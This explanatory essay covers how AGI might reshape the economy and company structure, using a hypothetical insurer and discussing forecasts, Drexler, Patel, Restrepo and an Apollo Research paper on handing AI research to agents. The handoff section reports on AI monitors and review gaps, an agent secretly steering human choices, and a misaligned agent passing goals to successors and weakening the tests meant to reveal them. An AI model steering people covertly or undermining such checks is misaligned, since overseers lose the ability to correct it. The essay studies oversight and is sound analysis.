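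AI revenue could beat forecasts without changing the economy much. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue of $100 billion a year is very large for two young companies, but it equals only about 0.3% of American output, and some of it comes from other countries. AI may be worth more to customers than they pay for it, but it would have to be worth many times more to show up clearly in national figures.

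Epoch AI quotes Patel's view that models become impressive as fast as people who forecast early AGI expect, but become useful only as fast as people who forecast late AGI expect. Epoch AI thinks the 2025 results largely support this, except perhaps for revenue. Forecasters also overestimated public concern, predicting that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's biggest problem by the end of 2025, when only about 0.6% did.

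In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) examined whether people expect this to last. They surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the general public. Each group forecast the American economy for 2030 and 2050, first as they expected it to turn out, and then under slow, moderate and rapid scenarios much like LEAP's.

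All five groups expected AI to improve substantially by 2030. The average economist gave a 61.4% chance of moderate or rapid progress. Yet the median person in every group expected economic growth of 2.5% a year, above the 1.7% to 2.0% that government agencies and private forecasters typically predict. To explain their forecasts, economists pointed to slow adoption, an ageing population, infrastructure shortages and the gradual effects of earlier technologies.

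Even in the rapid scenario, where AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, experts expected annual economic growth of only about 4%. Economists as a group expected 3.5%. Growing at 4% instead of 2.5% for 20 years would make the economy about a third larger, a big but not unprecedented change. Experts expected the share of adults who have or want a job to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI causing about half of the fall, or roughly 10 million jobs.

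Karger and colleagues also separated disagreement about how fast AI will improve from disagreement about how very capable AI would affect the economy. Two experts may both forecast low growth, one because they expect AI to improve slowly and the other because they expect it to improve quickly but do little for growth. Economists' forecasts spread out further when they all assumed the rapid scenario, whereas they would have become much more alike if the pace of AI were the main source of disagreement. The researchers calculate that most of the disagreement about the long run comes from differing views of AI's economic effects. Forecasts also varied more within each group than between groups.

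These views differ widely, even among specialists. Karger and colleagues cite the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimates that AI will add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term. They also cite Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who give roughly even odds of "explosive" growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour. So although Erdil expects full automation to come late, he thinks its effects could be large.

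The economists have a strong case for the next few years, because companies still give agents limited authority and the effects so far have been as modest as most people expected. Their forecast for 2050 is less convincing. In the rapid scenario, companies would have had 20 years to adopt AI that could do most jobs, whereas the technologies economists usually compare it to still needed people to do most of the work.

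## What agents would do once AGI existed

An insurance company with an AGI would still have to decide which jobs to give it, which to leave to cheaper programs and which decisions to keep for people. Those choices depend on costs, law and trust as well as on what the AI can do, so a forecast date for AGI doesn't determine them.

### One claims department, arranged three ways

A hypothetical car insurer receives 1,000 claims a day. (All figures here are invented.) Each claim takes a handler an hour, so the department employs 125 handlers. It also uses four task-specific agents, which read claim forms, estimate repair costs from photographs, score claims for fraud and draft letters. When a driver reports that she reversed into a bollard, the agents return a summary, an estimate of £900, a low fraud score and a letter. A handler reads these and decides whether to pay. Managers decide how work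 moves between the agents and what counts as a good result.

Now the insurer puts a general agent in charge of the four narrow ones. Engineers call this agent an orchestrator. The orchestrator sees rust in the dent, which the photo agent ignored because it only estimates costs, and asks the driver when the damage happened. If the claim is under £5,000, the orchestrator then pays or refuses it without human approval. Managers still set the aims, such as paying valid claims within five days and keeping losses from fraud below 2%. Staff check a sample of decisions and hear appeals.

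Finally, the insurer lets agents set the aims too. The directors give them only a broad policy of making a profit, obeying the law and treating customers fairly. The agents find that investigating a claim of under £300 costs £40, and that 5% of these claims are false, costing an average of £200 each. Investigating saves at most £10 per claim on average, so they stop investigating small claims. This makes sense until customers find out, but becomes a mistake once more than 20% of small claims are false. The agents might also find that paying slowly raises profits because some customers give up. An auditor who checked only whether the department was meeting its targets might not notice if those targets were no longer good.

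| | Agents under managers | Orchestrator in charge | Agents also set the aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides a claim | a handler | the orchestrator, up to £5,000 | the orchestrator |
| Who sets the aims | managers | managers | agents, within the directors' policy |
| Who checks | the handler, on every claim | staff, on a sample and on appeal | mostly other agents, with human auditors |
| What the narrow agents do | one step each, for a handler | the same steps, for the orchestrator | the same steps, though agents may replace them |

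The narrow agents' work would hardly change, while people would go from making each decision to watching the results. Most companies today give their agents too little authority for this, but simple orchestrators, which assign work to other agents, already exist. R&D World describes Claude Science, an Anthropic product in which a coordinating agent starts specialist agents for individual tasks. A reviewer agent checks their citations and calculations before the user sees the results.

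Agents might also replace a company's managers before its front-line workers. *Looking back from 2041*, an imagined history, describes many firms with a human board and human workers for some tasks but effectively no human managers. That order is plausible for an insurer, since inspecting a crushed car still requires physical work and approving a budget doesn't.

### One agent, many services or a patchwork

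Most definitions of AGI bring to mind a single agent that can learn any job. Eric Drexler proposed an alternative, comprehensive AI services, while at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) starts from the idea that AI systems provide services by performing tasks. His slides for a January 2019 workshop, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, present the argument as a series of questions and answers. AI systems come from research and development, which consists of tasks that AI can automate. Automating them improves AI technology, including the tools for research. Eventually there is a service for almost anything people want and a fast way to build any that are missing.

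On this view, general intelligence lies in the ability to develop new services. Agents would still exist as useful products, but nobody would need a single agent with its own goals to run everything.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) suggests that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is general. For example, to produce a financial report, agent A asks agent B to find news and company filings, agent C to extract the figures and agent D to run the analysis, then writes the summary itself. Together they can produce a report that none of them could produce alone. Shared standards, such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, let agents from different companies connect to tools and to one another, so a patchwork could form without anybody planning it. It could grow gradually, or appear suddenly when somebody introduces a better orchestrator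 to coordinate the agents.

The three pictures differ in how agents would handle something new. Suppose a flood brings the insurer its first claims for soaked electric-car batteries. A single general agent would study battery damage and assess the claims. In Drexler's network, a development service would build and test a battery assessor. In a patchwork, the claims agent would find a carmaker's battery-testing agent and pay it for an assessment. The customer might not notice any difference, but a regulator would, because it could test the single agent before release and inspect the development service, whereas a patchwork has no launch date and no developer responsible for the whole.

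Tomašev and colleagues would therefore look for groups of agents that routinely solve problems no member could solve alone, across enough kinds of thinking to count as general. They don't say how many kinds are enough, the same difficulty Morris and colleagues had with "most tasks". Companies of people would also meet this standard. Tomašev and colleagues admit that including people could make the idea trivial, so they count a group of people and agents only in a weaker sense, and only if the agents set the objectives and give people narrow or physical jobs.

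The case for a patchwork has weakened in one respect since December 2025. It started from the weakness of individual agents, most of which could then manage programming tasks of less than three hours. A single current model can search for filings, extract figures and run an analysis, so the financial report no longer needs four different agents. A patchwork now seems less likely to reach AGI before any single system does, but companies may still use many agents because several can work at once and some are much cheaper than others.

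### Why tools tend to become agents

Drexler's services don't have to act on their own, and many people would prefer AI that only gives advice. The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that such tools will lose out to agents for two reasons.

The first reason to remove people from automated systems is economic. If a person causes half the delay in an automated trading system, faster software can never more than double the system's speed. The incentive to remove the person also grows as the software gets faster. If the person and the program each take one second, removing the person makes the system twice as fast. Once the program takes only a tenth of a second, removing the person makes it 11 times as fast.

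Branwen also argues that acting makes an AI better at finding answers. A tool that estimates car repair costs has to use the photographs it receives, but an agent can ask for one of the underside. It can also decide which cases to learn from and how long to think about each one. An agent can always just answer the question, so in principle it should do at least as well as a tool.

Branwen acknowledges that that last step assumes the agent has learned when not to act. OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents show that current agents sometimes haven't learned this. Branwen also accepts that law, fear of rare disasters and the risk of many agents failing at once may slow or stop the change.

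The economic argument seems the stronger of the two, though its force varies. Speed matters to a trader, who may lose a trade by being a second late, but hardly matters to a driver whose insurance claim takes an hour instead of a minute. The insurer would still save most of its claims handlers' wages. Both pressures apply to AI companies. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) quotes an Anthropic estimate that its Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for a person. Without the waiting, a session could finish in a fifth of the time. The company's total output would probably rise much less than fivefold, because people can work on one session while another waits.

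*Tools want to become agents* makes a separate argument that a tool asked for the best plan might suggest becoming an agent, because a good plan uses all the owner's resources and the AI may be the most valuable of these. This argument is weaker, as the post acknowledges, because the owner can reject the suggestion or tell the tool to leave itself out of the plan.

### Why companies might keep small models

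Companies already use cheaper models for simple work, and Tomašev and colleagues think this could continue. Even if leading models become much cheaper, specialised ones may still cost slightly less.

But a slight difference may not pay for a separate model. Let F be the yearly cost of building and maintaining a specialist, g the general model's price per task and s the specialist's. The specialist is worth having when the number of tasks a year is above

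F / (g − s)

Suppose the insurer's photo agent costs £60,000 a year to maintain and 1p per claim, while a general model charges 31p per claim. The specialist is cheaper above 200,000 claims a year, and the insurer handles 365,000. If the general model's price falls to 3p, the threshold rises to three million claims, and the insurer should drop the specialist. However, a general agent might also make specialists cheaper to build. If it could maintain this one for £600 a year, the threshold would fall to 30,000 claims, and the specialist would be worth keeping. Drexler's network is most likely to form in that case, with general systems producing narrow ones on demand.

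Accuracy can matter more than price. In a case Anthropic describes, researchers asked several scientific agents to retrieve sequences from a virus database. Even the strongest models weren't consistently accurate enough to build a reliable dataset. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% when the researchers added gget virus, a simple retrieval program that always handles a given request the same way.

General and narrow systems also work together in protein design. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* reports that Claude coordinated open-source protein-design tools such as RFdiffusion and ProteinMPNN, and could use up to 12,500 hours on advanced chips. In *Claude accelerates protein design*, Anthropic says people had minimal involvement beyond the information in the initial prompt. But that prompt was about 16,000 words long, so people had already supplied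 a good deal of expertise. Anthropic expects better results when experts guide the agent.

### Copying, speed and shared memory

So far the claims department has kept its old structure, with software doing some of the jobs. Dwarkesh Patel thinks this misses the largest change. In his essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, written with help from Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, he imagines companies in which every worker and manager is an AGI. He thinks these companies' main advantage would come from their workers and managers being digital.

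A company could copy its best AI worker, or a whole team that works well together, and run as many copies as its chips allowed. It could also spend far more on training each worker, since the cost would be spread over thousands of copies. If a hailstorm brought the insurer 20,000 claims in a day, its 125 handlers would need 20 working days to deal with them. With enough rented computing power, copies of one excellent AI handler could finish by that evening.

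Patel expects management to change even more. A chief executive now relies on summaries from layers of managers. An AI executive could send copies of itself to read every proposal and answer every customer, and a central version could absorb what they learned. Companies would spend heavily on that central version, perhaps billions of dollars a year, because each of its decisions would matter so much. They could also copy an entire successful firm, which human firms can't do because their people can't be copied.

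At the insurer, one copy might discover that a garage inflates its bills, and every other copy could have that information a minute later. A mistake would spread just as fast, so if the garage was honest, every copy would wrongly treat its customers as suspects.

Today's agents can share notes, but their weights don't normally change as they work, so Patel's idea of merging their experience remains speculative. Copies of a model can still pursue a task in ways their company would forbid, so he is too confident in expecting them to have no conflict of interest with it. He is more convincing when he argues that a firm and its shareholders would still have conflicting interests, because the AI executive would know everything about the company while the owners would know almost nothing. He was only "25% sure" that the essay roughly describes how such firms would work.

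Patel's firms and the patchwork also imply opposite changes in company size. Following the economist Ronald Coase, Patel reasons that firms exist because it is often cheaper to organise work inside a company than to buy it on the market. If copies of one AI communicate almost perfectly, work inside the firm becomes cheaper and firms grow. But the shared standards that Tomašev and colleagues describe make it cheaper to hire an outside agent, which favours smaller firms. The insurer's choice between building a battery assessor and hiring the carmaker's would depend on which cost fell further. Patel doubts that one giant firm would take over the economy, because a company needs profits and losses in a real market to learn when its plans are wrong.

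### What large teams of agents have done

Companies have already tried copying agents on a large scale. Pistillo and colleagues report that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. In November, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each workday of human labour. For its Navier–Stokes solution, OpenAI ran around 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours. They produced 130 billion tokens, about 13 million per agent. A person would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read the full output.

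Nobody had to read the whole proof, because a computer could check it. The proof was a success for copying and coordination, but no program could check in the same way whether 20,000 claims decisions were fair.

Anthropic's search for new enzymes is closer to ordinary research. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues had Claude survey 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins. The researchers chose to look for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours, a total of roughly 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work for one person. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026) reports that the agents identified 3,500 candidates and narrowed these to 20.

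One of the 20 was a family of enzymes from viruses that infect bacteria. The gene for the enzyme sits beside a row of repeated DNA units, each about 200 letters long, somewhat like the repeats in CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted for editing genes. Conventional software sorts sequences by features that people choose beforehand, so it can miss a pattern nobody thought to look for. According to Yoon and colleagues, records of the sessions show that Claude noticed the repeats by reading the DNA directly. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) says that the company's scientists gave "only high-level direction".

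Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, soon disputed how new and how independent the discovery was. He said that the Copenhagen team had studied the same enzymes for four years, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026). The team had also shared its unpublished work with Claude. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Mestre called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding". He didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team couldn't see them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on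 its own?* (2026).

Two groups often find the same thing independently, and a literature search wouldn't have turned up an unpublished result. Even a rediscovery would show that agents can spot an oddity in a vast amount of data, if nobody told them where to look. The session records are good evidence on that point, but Anthropic both made the claim and holds the records. An outside biologist with full access to them could settle much of the dispute.

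Either way, the search supports only part of Patel's picture. Copies are very useful when a job divides into thousands of separate pieces, as a database or a large number of claims does. But people chose the enzyme family, and human scientists did all the laboratory work. As of early October, nobody knew what the enzymes were for. Finding out takes experiments that depend on one another, so another 950 agents wouldn't necessarily speed it up much.

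### The handoff of AI research

The paper by Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for safety, centres on the difference between doing work and choosing its direction. It uses "handoff" to mean the gradual transfer of AI research from a company's staff to its AI agents. The handoff would be complete when agents built their successors with no person directing, doing, reviewing or approving any of the work. The paper cites companies' expectations that this will happen in 2027 or 2028.

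The researchers divide the transfer into work, review and decisions, and divide decisions into setting direction and authorisation. Setting direction means choosing the research questions and the experiments. Authorisation means approving steps where a mistake would be serious or hard to reverse, such as an expensive training run or the release of a model.

| What companies could hand over | How far it has gone | Proposed measures |
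|---|---|---|
| Doing the work | Claude writes over 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase | companies already publish several |
| Reviewing the work | people at Anthropic read about 50 of the 100,000 records that AI monitors flag each week | share of planted faults that everyone misses; time from an agent's action to a repair |
| Setting direction | people still set the main directions | level of automation for each kind of task; computing power that agents can spend without approval |
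| Authorisation | people still make the major decisions | list of decisions reserved for people; share of planted bad proposals that people reject; cases in which an agent decided anyway |

These measures are better than counting code because they track who makes the important choices. But an average doesn't show how the agents' work is spread across projects. When Anthropic says that Claude leads 26% of its research work, this could mean about a quarter of the tasks in every project, or every task in about a quarter of the projects. In the second case, some lines of research would already be running with hardly any human direction. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report any line of research in which agents lead every task.

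To test review, someone would plant faults, such as a code change with a hidden back door, and count how many got past both the AI monitors and the people behind them. American airports similarly add images of fake weapons to the X-ray screens that security staff watch. Anthropic's 50 human reviews a week cover about 0.0001% of agent activity or less. That might be enough if the monitors are excellent, and the planted faults would show whether it is. The results might make review look better than it is, because people and models both behave differently when they suspect a test.

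The speed of review also matters. In one OpenAI incident, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person started reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A serious incident could also overwhelm the reviewers. If it produced 5,000 flags and people could read 50 a week, clearing them would take almost two years. Staff would surely work faster in an emergency, but nobody knows whether they could work fast enough.

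Pistillo and colleagues also worry that people will approve whatever agents propose, as Claude Code's users mostly do. They cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent was secretly promoting. How worrying this is depends on how many would have chosen the same option anyway. The proposed test, which counts how many bad proposals people reject, is more informative because the tester knows the right answer.

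The most serious risk the paper describes is that a misaligned agent, one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, could pass those goals on to its successors and weaken the tests that would reveal them. Companies can't yet rule this out. But the summary overstates the evidence when it says that companies are increasingly handing over safety assessments and deployment decisions to agents. Later, the paper says that people still control such decisions, and that when Claude "leads" a task, people supervise it and approve the results. Apollo also tests companies' monitors, so it has an interest in more testing. Its proposal for a common reporting standard is still sensible, because each company now chooses what to disclose and how to measure it.

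### What people would still do

People might still earn wages even if agents could do the work, check it and choose its direction. Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, explains why in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He assumes that AI can do every kind of work with some finite amount of computing power, and that the supply of computing power keeps growing without limit. He then asks how a competitive economy would use both computers and people.

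Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, unless its value rises without limit. Producing energy and advancing science are likely examples. Other work is supplementary, so the economy can grow without more of it. He suggests crafts, hospitality and customer support as examples. In his model, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, but some supplementary work may stay entirely human because computing power is more valuable elsewhere. Fortune reported this as an argument that most human work won't be automated, but Restrepo calls it only an "intriguing possibility" for much of today's work.

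The cost of computing power would limit pay:

highest hourly wage = value of what the computing power needed to replace the worker for an hour could produce elsewhere

If the computing power needed to replace a claims handler for an hour could otherwise produce £15 worth of goods, an insurer would pay a handler at most £15 an hour. The wage stays above zero but stops rising as the economy grows, so workers' share of total income shrinks towards zero.

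That could take decades. In Restrepo's formula, the share can't exceed H / (Q + H), where Q is the economy's computing power and H is the computing power needed to replace everyone's work. He puts current capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second and uses a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ for replacing one person's work. At the low end, H for eight billion people is 8 × 10²⁴, about 8,000 times current capacity. Capacity would have to double 13 times before the limit fell to a half, which would take roughly two decades at the average pace since 2007. At the high end, it would have to double 23 times.

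Restrepo also concludes that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AI, because they could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. Individual workers could still lose, and their losses could be sudden if a missing AI ability, rather than a shortage of chips, had been holding automation back. Restrepo accepts that the conclusion fails if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for something scarce.

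*Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo by Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), gives rare minerals as an example of such a scarce input. They also object that he compares full automation with none, whereas today's workers start from partial automation. They note that wages have historically fallen when machines took over the most expert part of a job. The owners of AI might also become powerful enough to pay workers less than their work is worth. These strong objections make Restrepo's reassurance about wages much less secure than his point that income would shift to the owners of computers. To share that income, he suggests a universal payment or treating computing power as a public resource.

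Until AI can do everything, bottlenecks may raise some people's pay. For example, settling a serious insurance claim might take a desk assessment and a visit from an inspector. If agents make the assessment almost free, the number of claims the insurer can settle depends on how many inspectors it has, so it will pay more to get them. The argument fails once a machine can do the visit for less than the inspector's wage, or if the visit turns out not to be essential, for example because customers accept settlements based on video. Thompson and colleagues show that an economy can in theory keep growing without automating every task, so a job that only people can do isn't necessarily a bottleneck.

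But a machine that can do a job isn't necessarily cheaper than a person. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of visual tasks that computers could already do, which found that people would remain cheaper for many of them for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. They also took the best AI's score of 16% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test, as a sign that some abilities might need vastly more computing power. That evidence now looks weaker, because about a year later GPT-6 Astra almost completed the test's successor using OpenAI's own scaffold.

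Some customers may want a person even when an AI does the job better. Restrepo doubts that this would protect much work. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows its patient perfectly and is always available, and asks who would still insist on a human. Thompson and colleagues answer with the example of sport, where people pay to watch human effort, so a faster machine would be no substitute. Both seem right about their own example. Demand for human service lasts only where the person is part of what the customer is buying. Even there, wages could be low if millions of people who had lost other jobs all tried to become waiters or musicians.

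Accountability could also keep people in work. A driver whose claim is refused may want a person to hear her case and be able to change the decision, and the law may guarantee her one. But this wouldn't take many people. If 3% of the insurer's customers appealed and each appeal took an hour and a half, the insurer would need about six people instead of 125 handlers. If the law required a person to spend an hour on every refusal, and the insurer refused a tenth of its claims, it would need 13 people.

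Even those jobs depend on the rules. Lawmakers could decide that it is enough for the company to pay for its mistakes, whether a person or an agent made them. Or the insurer could keep a person in the post but give her 500 refusals to sign each day. She would have less than a minute for each, so she would be accountable for decisions she had no real chance to make.
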